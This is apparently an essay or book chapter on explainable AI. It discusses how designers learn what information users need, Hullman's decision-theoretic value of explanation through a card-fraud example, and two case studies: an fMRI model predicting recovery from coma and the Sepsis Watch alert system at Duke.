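Researchers who have never reviewed payments need to learn from reviewers which decisions the job involves. Interviews are the easiest way to do this. In a task analysis, researchers watch people work and break the job into steps, noting what the worker knows and decides at each one. This can reveal habits that reviewers forget to mention, such as phoning the merchant. In co-design, future users help sketch the tool, which shows how they would use information they don't yet have.

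For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) held scenario-based interviews, averaging 72 minutes, with nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors ranged from first-year residents to clinicians with more than 30 years' experience. They imagined using an AI system to choose drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating, while the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses of different levels. Each participant saw a mock screen with realistic buttons that did nothing, and described what the buttons should do and what they would do next. This method lets a doctor explain that she wants to know whether the system considered drugs the patient must not take, without having to ask about "variables" or "parameters".

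The researchers derived 60 types of action and 12 categories of information from 737 quotations. A second researcher recoded 160 of the quotations, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between coders after correcting for chance, was 83.5 per cent.

| Theme | Information | Example of what a user might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | User variables | How a patient's age and glucose level led to the recommended drugs |
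| | Alternative outcomes | What a different test score would have changed |
| How people made the model | Model specification | How accurate the model is |
| | Creators' assumptions | How the developers expected doctors to work with it |
| | Data sources and use | Whether the data came from one institution or the whole country |
| The user's surroundings | Cross-references | What the practice guidelines or state teaching standards recommend |
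| | Qualifications | Whether a pain specialist or a junior doctor rejected the recommendation |
| | Other users' experiences | What obstacles to treatment other doctors met |
| | Relationships with other users | Who else is making decisions about this patient |
| Accountability | Routes to support | How soon somebody will answer a question or correct an error |
| | Consequences for the user | What could happen to someone who acts on the output |
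| | Consequences for others | Whether the patient can afford the drug |

Feature attribution provides information in the first of these categories and counterfactuals in the second. An algorithm that has access only to the model and its inputs can't produce most of the rest. Participants mentioned cross-references most often, because they wanted to compare the output with sources they already trusted. Some also needed a quick response. One teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy any faith in the system, since students needed places now, and one doctor wanted answers to medical questions within about 20 minutes.

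Mansi and colleagues sorted the actions into three groups. They counted 200 interactions with the AI system, such as opening a patient's record, and 270 actions outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. The other 2,190 were changes in what participants thought, such as considering another drug or trusting the system less. A company that evaluated an explanation only by what users clicked would miss much of its effect. But the proportions may partly reflect the method, because people who think aloud in front of a screen that doesn't respond will mostly report thoughts.

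One example of how designers could use the catalogue is a system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk of violence. The designers might expect a risk score to make workers change their decisions about which cases to investigate. If workers mostly report wanting to consult a colleague or share their reasons, the designers should adapt the information to support those actions. They should also be careful with the term "the system", which participants used for the model, the explanation and the screen together. If a welfare worker says that the system doesn't fit the job, the designers may wrongly conclude that the model needs changing.

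The study is limited to a small set of interviews in two professions, and it records only what people expected to do. A more important limit for a normative theory is that it records what people wanted. One teacher didn't care what the developers had assumed about users as long as the output was favourable. A theory for schools might still require that information, because a wrong assumption could put other students in the wrong class.

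### From inferences to information

To decide whether to block or release the payment, the reviewer has to infer how likely it is to be fraudulent. That requires knowing what raised the flag and how often payments flagged for the same reason turn out to be fraud. A cardholder who contests a block has to infer which evidence would show the payment was genuine, and needs a list of the documents the company accepts.

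People may still be unable to draw the inference when the right information exists. Nyrup and Robinson distinguish five obstacles:

- Secrecy: the explainer is unwilling or not allowed to pass on the information, for example because it is a trade secret.
- Technical literacy: the audience doesn't know the vocabulary, such as what it means to "optimise" a model for a goal.
- Complexity: the audience understands the information, but there is too much of it to reason with in the time available.
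- Semantic mapping: the audience can follow what happens inside the model but can't relate it to anything they know about the world.
- Domain knowledge: the audience can relate it to the world but doesn't know enough about that part of the world to draw the inference.

They distinguish semantic mapping from domain knowledge with a made-up system that predicts traffic jams from street cameras. Its developers find that it uses a simple linear rule for a junction called J58: activity in a certain set of pixels makes congestion there more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, nobody can connect the rule to roads or cars, so it lacks a semantic mapping. If the pixels all show the turn-off onto R15, a main road to J58, people who know the city can see why the rule works and can ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert traffic from R15. In a third case, the pixels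 show a car park in another part of the city. Everyone knows what a car park is, but nobody can say how activity there leads to a jam at J58, so domain knowledge is missing.

All three versions of the rule are equally simple and could be reported equally faithfully. They differ only in what the audience can do with them. At the card company, a high score for "variable 17" would give reviewers no semantic mapping. If they learn that the card was used for three tiny purchases within minutes, experienced reviewers will suspect a thief testing a stolen card, while a newcomer may see nothing odd.

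Each obstacle needs its own remedy. A simplified picture of the model helps with complexity, and a general introduction to machine learning helps with technical literacy, but neither would explain the car park. Members of a profession usually share a vocabulary and much of their background knowledge, so a theory for their domain can predict which obstacles they will meet. Predicting obstacles is harder for audiences such as cardholders, who have little in common.

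### What the information is worth

A reviewer with a few minutes per payment can't read everything that might be relevant, but decision theory provides a way to choose. The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding with it minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. Harding and colleagues' goodness score for a message has the same form, but it applies to one known state of the world, while the value of information is an average over all the cases that may come up.

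Hullman and colleagues first calculate this value for an ideal agent, who knows how often each state occurs with each signal and always chooses the best action. In slightly simplified notation:

> Value(*V*) = E[ max E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*] ] − max E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

Here *V* is the information, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, E is an average, and each maximum is over the possible actions. In the first term, the agent chooses the best action for each possible value of *V*, while in the second it has to choose one action for all cases.

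Suppose that 30 per cent of flagged payments are fraudulent. Releasing a fraudulent payment costs 10, and blocking a good one costs 2. Without an explanation, releasing a flagged payment costs 0.30 × 10 = 3.00 on average and blocking it costs 0.70 × 2 = 1.40, so the reviewer should block them all. An explanation then shows that 40 per cent of the flags are based on a faulty signal, and that only 5 per cent of those payments are fraudulent. Since the overall rate is still 30 per cent, about 46.7 per cent of the remaining payments must be fraudulent.

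| Flags | Share of all flags | Probability of fraud | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of blocking | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the explanation | 100% | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.40 | Block |
| Faulty signal | 40% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.90 | Release |
| Other flags | 60% | 0.467 | 4.67 | 1.07 | Block |

With the explanation, the reviewer releases the payments with the faulty signal and blocks the others. The average cost is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.07 = 0.84, so the explanation saves 1.40 − 0.84 = 0.56 per flagged payment.

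Another explanation might divide the flags into two equal groups with fraud probabilities of 0.25 and 0.35. Blocking is better whenever the probability of fraud, *p*, is above 1/6, because 10*p* is then greater than 2(1 − *p*). Both groups are above this threshold, so the reviewer blocks everything as before and the explanation is worth nothing, even though it is true and the reviewer might find it interesting.

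This result depends on the costs. If a missed fraud cost 5 instead of 10, the threshold would be 2/7, or about 0.286. The reviewer would then release the group at 0.25, and the second explanation would be worth 0.125. Two card companies could therefore need different explanations from the same model, which affects how broadly a domain should be defined. The explanation about the faulty signal, however, is worth at least as much as the other whatever the costs are. When people disagree about the costs, Hullman and her co-authors suggest looking for rankings that hold at any costs, or for an explanation's lowest value over a range of payoffs. Doctors, for instance, may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient than in an older one.

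The explanation is worth 0.56 only to a reviewer who does not already know which signal raised each flag and how often that signal is wrong. For a reviewer who knows both, the average cost would be 0.84 with or without the explanation. Hullman and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the model's inputs and prediction, if an algorithm computed the explanation from those alone. This result covers LIME and SHAP scores. The agent knows how the inputs relate to the state of the world, so they can already work out anything the explanation could reveal about it. For the same reason, the prediction adds nothing for an agent who has the inputs.

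Real people often have information they can't fully use. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A misinformed agent misreads what the inputs imply, and an explanation can help by making the relevant pattern easier to see. A misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this agent judge whether the model is right in a particular case. In both cases, the person needs some knowledge of the domain to benefit. Someone who knows nothing about payments can't tell whether a feature score makes sense, and would need a direct statement such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that XAI researchers often don't count such statements of uncertainty as explanations.

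The ideal agent is still useful for estimating how much performance on a task could improve. In another example, an estate agent predicts house prices. An ideal agent who knew a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would have an average error 24.2 percentage points lower than one who knew only the general distribution of prices. The paper calls this reduction the theoretic value of explanation, because explaining these inputs can at most help people to extract the information they contain. Human estimates already contain much of this information, so the three facts reduce the error by only 9 points for an ideal agent who starts with a human's estimate. If this reduction had been close to zero, better explanations of the inputs could have done little to improve the human estimates.

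Such calculations work only if the payoffs include everything that matters. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that decision theory suits some choices poorly, such as investing in an unusual start-up, where past data may be a bad guide. A reader of the blog post raised a moral difficulty, using the example of an AI counsellor that correctly predicts a student will probably regret majoring in physics because the department mistreats women. Given this explanation, some students might enrol out of indignation. Their decisions would look worse if regret were the only measure, but the reader thought the counsellor should give the explanation anyway. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases in which the decision problem leaves out something of value. In such cases, people building a domain theory have to return to its purposes and correct the payoffs, or accept that people should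 have some information whatever its effect on their decisions.

### Choosing the form and the explainer

Dhar and colleagues consider the form of an explanation last, after who needs it and what it should contain. The card company could show the reviewer a chart of feature scores, or a sentence stating that payments flagged by this signal are nearly always genuine. The sentence seems better suited to a decision that takes a few minutes. But if the company knows the signal is faulty, it should repair the model, which will leave less to explain.

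Software can help choose among explanation methods. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a system that treats the choice as a debate. In its example, an estate agency has to explain a predicted house price to a customer. The system represents facts about the customer and the methods as arguments, some of which attack others. It accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat every attack on it. For instance, the customer's wish to know about one house might defeat the argument for a general summary of the model. The agency gets a choice of method and a record of the reasons, which an auditor can dispute.

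The system depends on the agency already having an accurate account of what the customer knows and intends. At this stage it is a method for organising what the builders have learned about their audience. Methnani and her co-authors don't offer it as a replacement for interviews or participatory design, and they leave tests with real customers to later work.

Choosing a form of explanation can also mean designing a conversation. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, the 2026 revision of the framework, Nyrup and colleagues argue that explaining is better understood as interaction than as a transfer of information. They draw on activity theory, which came from the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexei Leont'ev and was taken up by researchers in human-computer interaction in the early 1990s. Activity theorists study what people do with tools in a particular cultural and historical setting,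 so they look at the whole activity, not just the message.

*Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) applies the theory to automated moderation of online content, where either developers or users can begin an explanation. When the rules are vague, content creators work out their own explanations. A designer who considers only the company's messages to users would overlook these.

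Nyrup and his co-authors develop the revised framework through three cases: feature attribution, the design of an interface, and AI literacy lessons in a classroom. The lessons are an unusual subject for XAI research, which has mostly been separate from work on AI literacy even though both aim to help people use AI in an informed way. The paper uses the cases to connect the two fields, and argues that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and setting as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness.

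For the card company, the revision would favour a screen that lets the reviewer ask follow-up questions, such as whether other payments from the same device turned out to be fraudulent. Each piece of information is then harder to value, because the value of an answer depends on the question and on what the reviewer has already learned. The company can still value the whole exchange by comparing reviewers' decisions with and without it.

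### Testing and revising

The value of an explanation for real people has the same definition as before, but researchers have to measure it in an experiment. They give one group the inputs, the prediction and the explanation, and another group only the inputs and the prediction. Hullman and her co-authors call the difference between the groups' average payoffs the behavioural value of the explanation.

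In the payments example, suppose that reviewers without the explanation block every flagged payment, at an average cost of 1.40. With the explanation, they might release only half of the payments flagged by the faulty signal, because they don't fully trust the explanation. The cost is then 1.12, so the explanation is worth 0.28, half of its ideal value. If they instead release all of those payments but also become less cautious and release a third of the others, the cost rises to 1.56 and the explanation's value is minus 0.16. The value can also exceed the ideal agent's 0.56. If reviewers had been releasing half of all flagged payments at random, at a cost of 2.20, and the explanation led them to decide perfectly, it would be worth 1.36.

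In the blog post, Hullman recommends first calculating whether the inputs could improve an ideal agent's decisions, and then whether they would add anything to what the intended users already know. Researchers would run the experiment only if both values are high, and then compare its result with those values. Many experiments have found that explanations do little for decisions, and without these calculations it is difficult to tell whether the explanation was bad or no explanation could have helped. For instance, an experiment with the 0.25 and 0.35 groups would find no benefit even if every reviewer understood the explanation perfectly.

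The ideal agent's results are harder to calculate when the inputs are images or long texts. Every chest X-ray is different, so an agent who knew the data would seem to get every case right by recognising the image. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check that the agent does about equally well on data they set aside. Participants must then see the grouped cases too. If they see the original images, they may have information that the agent lacks, and the agent's result no longer shows the best that participants could do.

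The experiment should also use the real task. Reviewers who have an hour and no queue of waiting payments may use an explanation that they would skip at work. Some researchers have therefore run experiments with professional fraud analysts. If the test goes badly, the builders can use the reason to decide which step to repeat. If reviewers can't say what the explanation means, they may need a different form of explanation or some training. If they understand it but make the same decisions as they would without it, the builders have probably chosen the wrong information.

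A theory that passes its tests will still need revision. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) treats explanations as a way of learning. What people need to learn depends on their role and experience and can change over time, so the paper recommends assessing needs repeatedly. A new reviewer may need to learn why three tiny purchases are suspicious, while someone with a year's experience may need to hear only about exceptions. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but the arithmetic of the card-payment example also supports its main recommendation. If the card company repairs the faulty signal, and the fraud rate among the payments it flags rises from 5 per cent to more than one in six, reviewers who still rely on the old explanation will release payments they should block.

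## Predicting recovery from coma

Besides the invented card company, Nyrup and Robinson apply their framework to a real model that predicts whether people with severe brain injuries will regain consciousness. Doctors and families rely on such predictions to choose treatments and sometimes to decide whether to continue life support. Doctors usually make these predictions by watching for signs of awareness at the bedside. A patient who is aware but unable to move may show none, and according to *Mapping fMRI research in disorders of consciousness*, the misdiagnosis rate from bedside scales alone is as high as 36 to 40 per cent.

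### The model and its record

Song, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks*, developed the model with patients at an army hospital in Beijing. "Coma" is a loose term for their condition, since all had been injured at least a month earlier. Of the 112 patients in the study, 82 were in a vegetative state, in which people have periods of wakefulness but show no awareness. The other 30 were minimally conscious, with limited awareness.

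Each patient spent seven or eight minutes in an fMRI scanner, which records changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Researchers call two regions functionally connected when their activity rises and falls together. Song and colleagues calculated 253 measures of connection from the scans and selected five for the model. They added the patient's age, the time since the injury, and two variables for its cause (physical trauma, a stroke or a lack of oxygen).

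The model combines these nine inputs like a linear credit score. The total predicts the patient's score, at least a year later, on a standard scale of consciousness from 0 to 23. A total of 13.9 or more counts as a prediction of recovery, meaning at least the ability to follow commands.

Song and colleagues set the model's weights using 63 patients and then tested it on two other groups. One group was from the same hospital but was scanned on a different machine, and the other was from a hospital in Guangzhou.

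| | Beijing test group | Guangzhou test group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 24 |
| Patients who recovered consciousness | 12 | 6 |
| Accuracy of the model | 88% | 88% |
| Correct predictions of recovery | 10 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| Correct predictions of no recovery | 12 of 14 | 15 of 15 |
| Accuracy with clinical data alone | 68% | 83% |

This is impressive for such a simple model, but the groups were small. With 25 patients, an observed accuracy of 88 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 69 to 97 per cent. In Guangzhou, adding the scans to the clinical data produced just one more correct prediction. The predicted scores were also less precise than the yes-or-no predictions might suggest. In the training group, they accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in patients' later scores, but this fell to 28 per cent when Song and colleagues corrected for having fitted the model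 to the same patients.

Song and colleagues conclude that the model is interpretable and can "reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors". Nyrup and Robinson find three grounds for this in the study. The model is simple enough for people to see how much each input contributes. Neuroscientists already recognise the inputs, such as named brain regions. Earlier research also helps explain some of the weights. For example, the most informative input was the connection between a region of the default mode network, which is involved in inward-directed thought, and a region of the executive control network, which supports active exploration of the surroundings. In healthy people, activity in these two regions tends to move in opposite directions. An earlier study found the same pattern between such networks in patients who recovered consciousness, but not in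 patients whose consciousness was still impaired. Consistent with this, the model gives a lower score when activity in the two regions rises and falls together.

The Beijing hospital soon put the model to use. Chen's *Doctors said the coma patients would never wake. AI said they would* describes a 19-year-old who had spent six months in a vegetative state. Doctors gave him 7 points out of 23, which gave his family the legal right to end life support. The model gave him more than 20, and he woke. Quartz's *An algorithm is learning to detect whether patients will wake* reports that doctors had used the model to evaluate over 300 people by later in 2018, and told families not to base their decision solely on its score. One 36-year-old man made a full recovery within a year, although both his doctors and the model had predicted he would not.

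The researchers had not yet shared the model's accuracy in this wider use, and neither those results nor an independent test seems to have appeared since. Results from clinical use would also be hard to interpret, because if a family ends life support after the model predicts a poor outcome, no one can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Prognostic Evaluation of Disorders of Consciousness by Using Resting-State fMRI* (Le Cause, Bonanno and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, none of which tests the model. Some other groups have turned to information that is easier to collect. *Predicting Long-Term Recovery of Consciousness in Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness* (Magliacano, Liuzzi and colleagues, 2022) validated an index based on bedside scores, and *Construction and validation of a prognostic model for clinical outcomes* (Feng and Zhang, 2026) used bedside scales, laboratory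 results and other clinical data from 304 patients. Song and colleagues' model is best regarded as a promising prototype that has passed two small tests.

### Further research

A neuroscientist who wants to build on the study has to infer whether the correlations in the model agree with earlier findings, and what they imply about how consciousness returns. These inferences require the names of the brain regions, the weights and the relevant literature, all of which are available. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is highly explainable for this purpose.

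Song and colleagues don't discuss whether the five brain measures reflect something real or just chance patterns among 63 patients, but their study provides some help in judging this. They repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the training group and published how often each measure was selected. They also released their code and every patient's brain signals, so other researchers can check the analysis.

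One of the five measures is the connection between a region in the auditory network and a region in the visual network. Song and colleagues discuss why the default mode and executive control networks matter, but they don't give a comparable account of this connection. As with the car park in the traffic example, people can tell what the input is but not why it predicts anything. A researcher might take this as a reason to start another study. Nyrup and Robinson point out that scientists would miss new discoveries if they accepted only models that fitted existing knowledge completely, but could hardly make sense of a correlation that had no connection to anything they knew. Exploratory research can manage with a loose connection to existing knowledge, but Nyrup and Robinson would be more conservative when patients' health is at stake.

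### Using the model in a new hospital

Suppose the medical director of another hospital has to decide whether to use the model now or wait for a local test. Her patients differ from those in Beijing and Guangzhou in age, income and genetics. Nyrup and Robinson assume that she has no new data and must decide from an explanation of the existing model. She therefore has to infer whether the correlations in the model also hold among her patients.

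Philosophers of science call this kind of inference extrapolation, and it always needs background knowledge beyond the original results. If one group is a representative sample of the other, knowing this may be enough. If the groups differ, the director has to know what made the correlations hold, because her patients may lack something the correlations depended on or have something that interferes with them.

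The weights do not contain this information. Neuroscientists still disagree about how to interpret activity in the default mode network, and studies have linked it to childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and meditation experience. Suppose that many of the director's patients took antidepressants before they were injured. Nobody knows whether this would bias the predictions, but if the drugs have a lasting effect on the network, the model could systematically overestimate or underestimate these patients' chances of recovery, even if its overall accuracy stayed at 88 per cent.

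Scan quality may also affect the score. Among 40 healthy volunteers, Song and colleagues found that clearer signals tended to go with higher values for the part of the score that comes from the scans (a correlation of 0.36). The volunteers had no brain injury to recover from, so a noisy scanner might make a patient's prospects look worse than they are. Song and colleagues recommend standardising scans and say that a new hospital may have to recalibrate the model.

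Some differences between hospitals are easier to adjust for. In the Beijing test group, 91 per cent of the predictions of recovery were correct, compared with 67 per cent in Guangzhou. One reason is that only a quarter of the Guangzhou patients recovered, against almost half in Beijing. Even if the model had recognised both the patients who would recover and those who would not as well as it did in Beijing, the lower recovery rate would have reduced the figure to 78 per cent. If the director knows her own hospital's recovery rate, she can make the same adjustment without knowing any neuroscience.

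Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is only partly explainable for this purpose. Because its inputs have clear meanings, the director can list possible risks, such as antidepressants, but current neuroscience isn't enough for her to judge how serious they are. An algorithm that analysed the model more closely wouldn't help, because the missing facts are about brains.

She should test the model on new data if she can. Nyrup and Robinson mention critics of explainability requirements who argue that patients gain more from accurate models than from simple ones, and a local test would show how accurate this one is. If the hospital has old scans of similar patients, it can run the published code on them and compare the predictions with what happened. Otherwise it will have to wait at least a year for outcomes. Suitable scans can be scarce. *Multimodal Prediction of 3- and 12-Month Outcomes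 in ICU Patients* had them for only 45 of its 77 patients with complete follow-up data.

### Weighing the prediction for one patient

A doctor will usually have other evidence besides the model's prediction. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme known to correlate with recovery. If the model and the test both point to recovery, how much more confident the doctor should be depends on how independent the two results are.

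How much an enzyme test adds to the model's prediction depends on whether both reflect the same process. In Guangzhou, a quarter of all the patients recovered, compared with two thirds of those for whom the model predicted recovery. Suppose a positive enzyme test is three times as common among patients who will recover as among those who won't. If the enzyme comes from a separate process, so that the test and the prediction are independent among patients with the same outcome, a positive test triples the odds of recovery from 2:1 to 6:1, raising the probability from 67 to 86 per cent. But if the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme, every patient with a favourable prediction might test positive. A positive test would then leave the probability at 67 per cent.

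The results can also conflict. In the Beijing test group, 2 of the 14 patients whom the model classified as unlikely to recover recovered anyway (14 per cent). A positive result from an independent enzyme test would raise the chance of recovery to 33 per cent, which is a good reason to keep an open mind but not to dismiss the prediction.

Researchers could measure how much each kind of evidence overlaps with every other kind, but ten kinds make 45 pairs. A doctor who knows the biology, such as where an enzyme comes from, can judge which results are likely to overlap without measuring every pair. For example, *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* (Bonanno, Cardile and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that used repeated measurements of neuron-specific enolase, an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. A lack of oxygen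 can raise its level, and Song and colleagues' model already lowers the score of patients whose injury had that cause. A doctor should therefore suspect some overlap between the enzyme level and the cause of injury, but can't calculate its size from the model's weights.

Nyrup and Robinson also ask which of two patients should have priority for treatment if one has a predicted score of 18 and a negative enzyme test, and the other has a predicted score of 13 and a positive test. The second patient is just below the cut-off for recovery. But the published results for the Beijing test group imply that the predicted scores are typically off by about five points, which is as large as the gap between the two patients. A doctor who saw only the nine inputs and their weights could not know this.

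Some of what doctors need may be impossible to write down. Nyrup and Robinson cite clinicians who argue that medical judgement depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Doctors may have to work with a model for some time before they know how much weight to give it, and they may then find more that needs explaining. The nurses who interpret sepsis alerts at one American hospital developed their skill partly this way. Nyrup and Robinson judge the model only partly explainable for clinical reasoning, too.

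### Patients and families

Song and colleagues say their model could reassure scientists and physicians. Patients and their families are another audience, and they face a different decision. Keeling and Nyrup, in *Explainable Machine Learning, Patient Autonomy, and Clinical Reasoning*, start from the prevailing view in medical ethics that patients can give informed consent to a treatment only if they understand the reasons for the diagnosis. On this view, doctors and patients should also decide together, using the medical evidence and the patient's beliefs and values. Complex models make this difficult because they can obscure both the reasons for a recommendation and the value judgments behind it. An unconscious patient can't take part, so relatives usually have to speak for them.

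Song and colleagues' model is simple, but it involves value judgements that a family would not notice from its weights. The cut-off of 13.9 treats the rate of missed recoveries and the rate of false hopes as equally important. A family may think it far worse to end the life support of someone who would have woken. The definition of recovery also includes people who can follow commands but can't live independently, which was true of 20 of the 31 patients in the study who recovered consciousness. The other 11 could live independently, but none could return to work or school.

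Relatives may know better than the doctors whether the patient would have wanted to live like that, so these numbers are more useful to them than a list of brain regions. Families should also know that 2 of the 29 test patients who were predicted not to recover did recover. The Beijing doctors were right to tell families not to rely entirely on the score, but families also need to know roughly how reliable it is.

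Keeling and Nyrup argue that what to explain, to whom, how and when depends on the logic of clinical reasoning. They defend an account based on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who studied how people come up with hypotheses to explain what they observe, a process he called abduction. Stanley and Nyrup (2020) also draw on Peirce and divide diagnosis into generating hypotheses, selecting some to pursue, and evaluating how probable they are.

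A recovery score can affect the earlier stages as well as the evaluation. Doctors gave one patient 7 points, and the model gave him more than 20. The difference was a reason to consider that he might have more awareness than he could show, and to examine him again. If relatives hear only the final probability, they can't discuss which possibilities the doctors considered or whether another test would be worthwhile. They need some of the explanation before the doctors finish their assessment.

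### The astrology objection

Relatives are also the audience in the astrology example. If an explanation's only purpose is to provide a coherent story, then the position of the stars counts as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson's main reply is that accuracy is nearly always a purpose too.

Nyrup and Robinson argue that making truth part of the definition of a good explanation, in order to exclude astrology, wouldn't settle the dispute, because believers think astrology is true. With or without that change, a critic would have to show that the stars don't influence recovery. It is also easy to show that the stars don't influence this model's prediction, since they are not among its nine inputs.

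This is a convincing defence against astrology, but a more ordinary explanation is a harder test for the framework. Suppose a doctor tells the family, "The parts of his brain that should work together no longer do, so he won't wake up." This is coherent and based on something the model actually measures, and relatives may find it more satisfying than error rates. But they can't infer from it that the prediction might be wrong, or what his life would be like if he recovered. Under the framework, the doctor's explanation is inadequate only if someone in the conversation cares about those inferences.

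In medicine there is a good reason to care about them, because relatives who decide about life support need to understand the evidence. The reply therefore succeeds in this domain, but it depends on medical ethics. A theory of explanation for coma care should include supporting that decision among its purposes from the start, so that a hospital can't drop that purpose because a simpler story is more comforting.

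Nyrup and Robinson allow an exception for terminal illness, but it is harder to justify while relatives are still deciding whether to continue life support. The explanation would comfort the relatives, while the patient would suffer the consequences of a mistake. After the patient has died, no treatment depends on the explanation, so a doctor has more reason to put consolation first.

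## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the leading cause of death in American hospitals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, point out that a patient can die within a few hours of the first symptoms, while the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours. Doctors therefore often have to choose a treatment before they can be sure of the diagnosis. The diagnosis may be disputed even afterwards, because sepsis has several competing definitions and experts who review the same case often disagree.

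### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina uses an alert system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The system's developers, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that about a fifth of the patients admitted to Duke develop sepsis and that about a tenth of those die in hospital. An earlier alert had failed there. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications.

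Clinicians at Duke thought most treatment failures happened after someone had recognised the sepsis. A federal protocol requires dozens of steps in the first six hours, and staff in a busy department can easily miss one. The team therefore designed much of Sepsis Watch to track whether staff had completed the steps.

The alerts come from a deep neural network that uses 86 variables, by Duke Health's count, including vital signs, test results and medical history. Every hour it estimates how likely each adult patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows a red card for a patient who scores above 60 per cent and a black card for one who already meets the criteria. A nurse reviews the cards and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. The nurse then tracks the treatment in the app until it is complete.

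At the red threshold, only 20 per cent of the model's alerts were correct, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports an average of seven high-risk patients a day during the six-month pilot, of whom perhaps one or two would have been true cases. A red card is a good reason to examine a patient before deciding whether to start treatment.

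### What the team explained

Sendak and colleagues did not try to explain individual scores, mainly because the protocol is the same whatever caused the sepsis, so explaining the cause would not change what the doctor does next. They also noted that doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing in detail how the tests work. Doctors know how often a test is wrong, and regulators make sure it is reliable.

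The team explained the system as a whole instead. They worked with clinicians to design a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that resembles a drug label. It describes the data the model uses, what it predicts and how well it did in tests. In data from six months of emergency visits, the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it about 94 per cent of the time. The sheet also warns staff not to diagnose sepsis from the score alone, and not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation. At staff meetings, the team presented cases of sepsis that the model had caught and others it had missed.

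The development team, which included doctors and nurses, chose not to give reasons for each score. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight nurses a few months after the launch. Some doctors said they needed to know why and how the model had made a prediction. They asked the nurses why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, and the nurses could not tell them.

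The model predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, so a patient it flags may still seem well. One nurse thought this was what people most often failed to understand. Because this part of the explanation is the same for every patient, staff can learn it from a sheet or a training session.

Answering another doctor's complaint requires facts about the particular case. This doctor was convinced that blood cultures weighed heavily in the model, because a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to come an hour after every order for one. If that is right, the alert partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and counting it as a second opinion would be a mistake. Doctors could avoid this mistake if the nurse told them that the order had raised the score. The argument from standard treatment shows that doctors don't need to know what caused the sepsis, but they still have to judge whether the patient has it.

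### The nurses in between

The nurses who made the calls belonged to the hospital's rapid response team, and the developers trained them in person. The nurses soon went beyond their instructions. Before calling, they opened the patient's full record so that they could mention details such as a cough or antibiotics already under way. They grouped calls about several patients together and avoided calling just before a shift change. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the new tool had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors and someone had to restore them. They argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work.

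In practice, a doctor received an explanation for each alert. It came from a nurse who had read the record, and it described the patient rather than the model. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that this took effort. They conclude that a model's outputs need not be explainable, but that clinical decisions do need reasons, and that people have to work to get from an output to a reasoned decision.

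The arrangement has drawbacks. Nurses sometimes waited for more data before they felt confident enough to call, which lost some of the time gained by the model's early warning. Doctors found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that passing on the alert matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares two other emergency departments before and after they introduced a different model. Completion of the treatment protocol rose by 5.0 percentage points, and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported notifying the doctor, as they did in about 55 per cent of cases. However, other changes in the departments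 could have contributed to the improvements, and nurses may have been quicker to notify doctors about the sickest patients.

### Who decides what

A theory of explanation for sepsis alerts in emergency departments can start from the decisions that people make around Sepsis Watch.

| Person | Decision | What they have to infer | Facts that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, before the call | Call now, wait or don't call | Whether the doctor would learn anything | The card's colour, the patient's record, treatment already under way |
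| Emergency doctor | Treat, order tests or wait | Whether this patient has sepsis or soon will | Findings at the bedside, how often red alerts are right, whether the alert reflects anything new |
| Nurse, after the call | Which step to chase | Whether treatment is on schedule | Steps still missing and the time left |
| Hospital leaders | Start, change or switch off the system | Whether it helps patients here | Tests on local data, number of false alerts, patients' outcomes |

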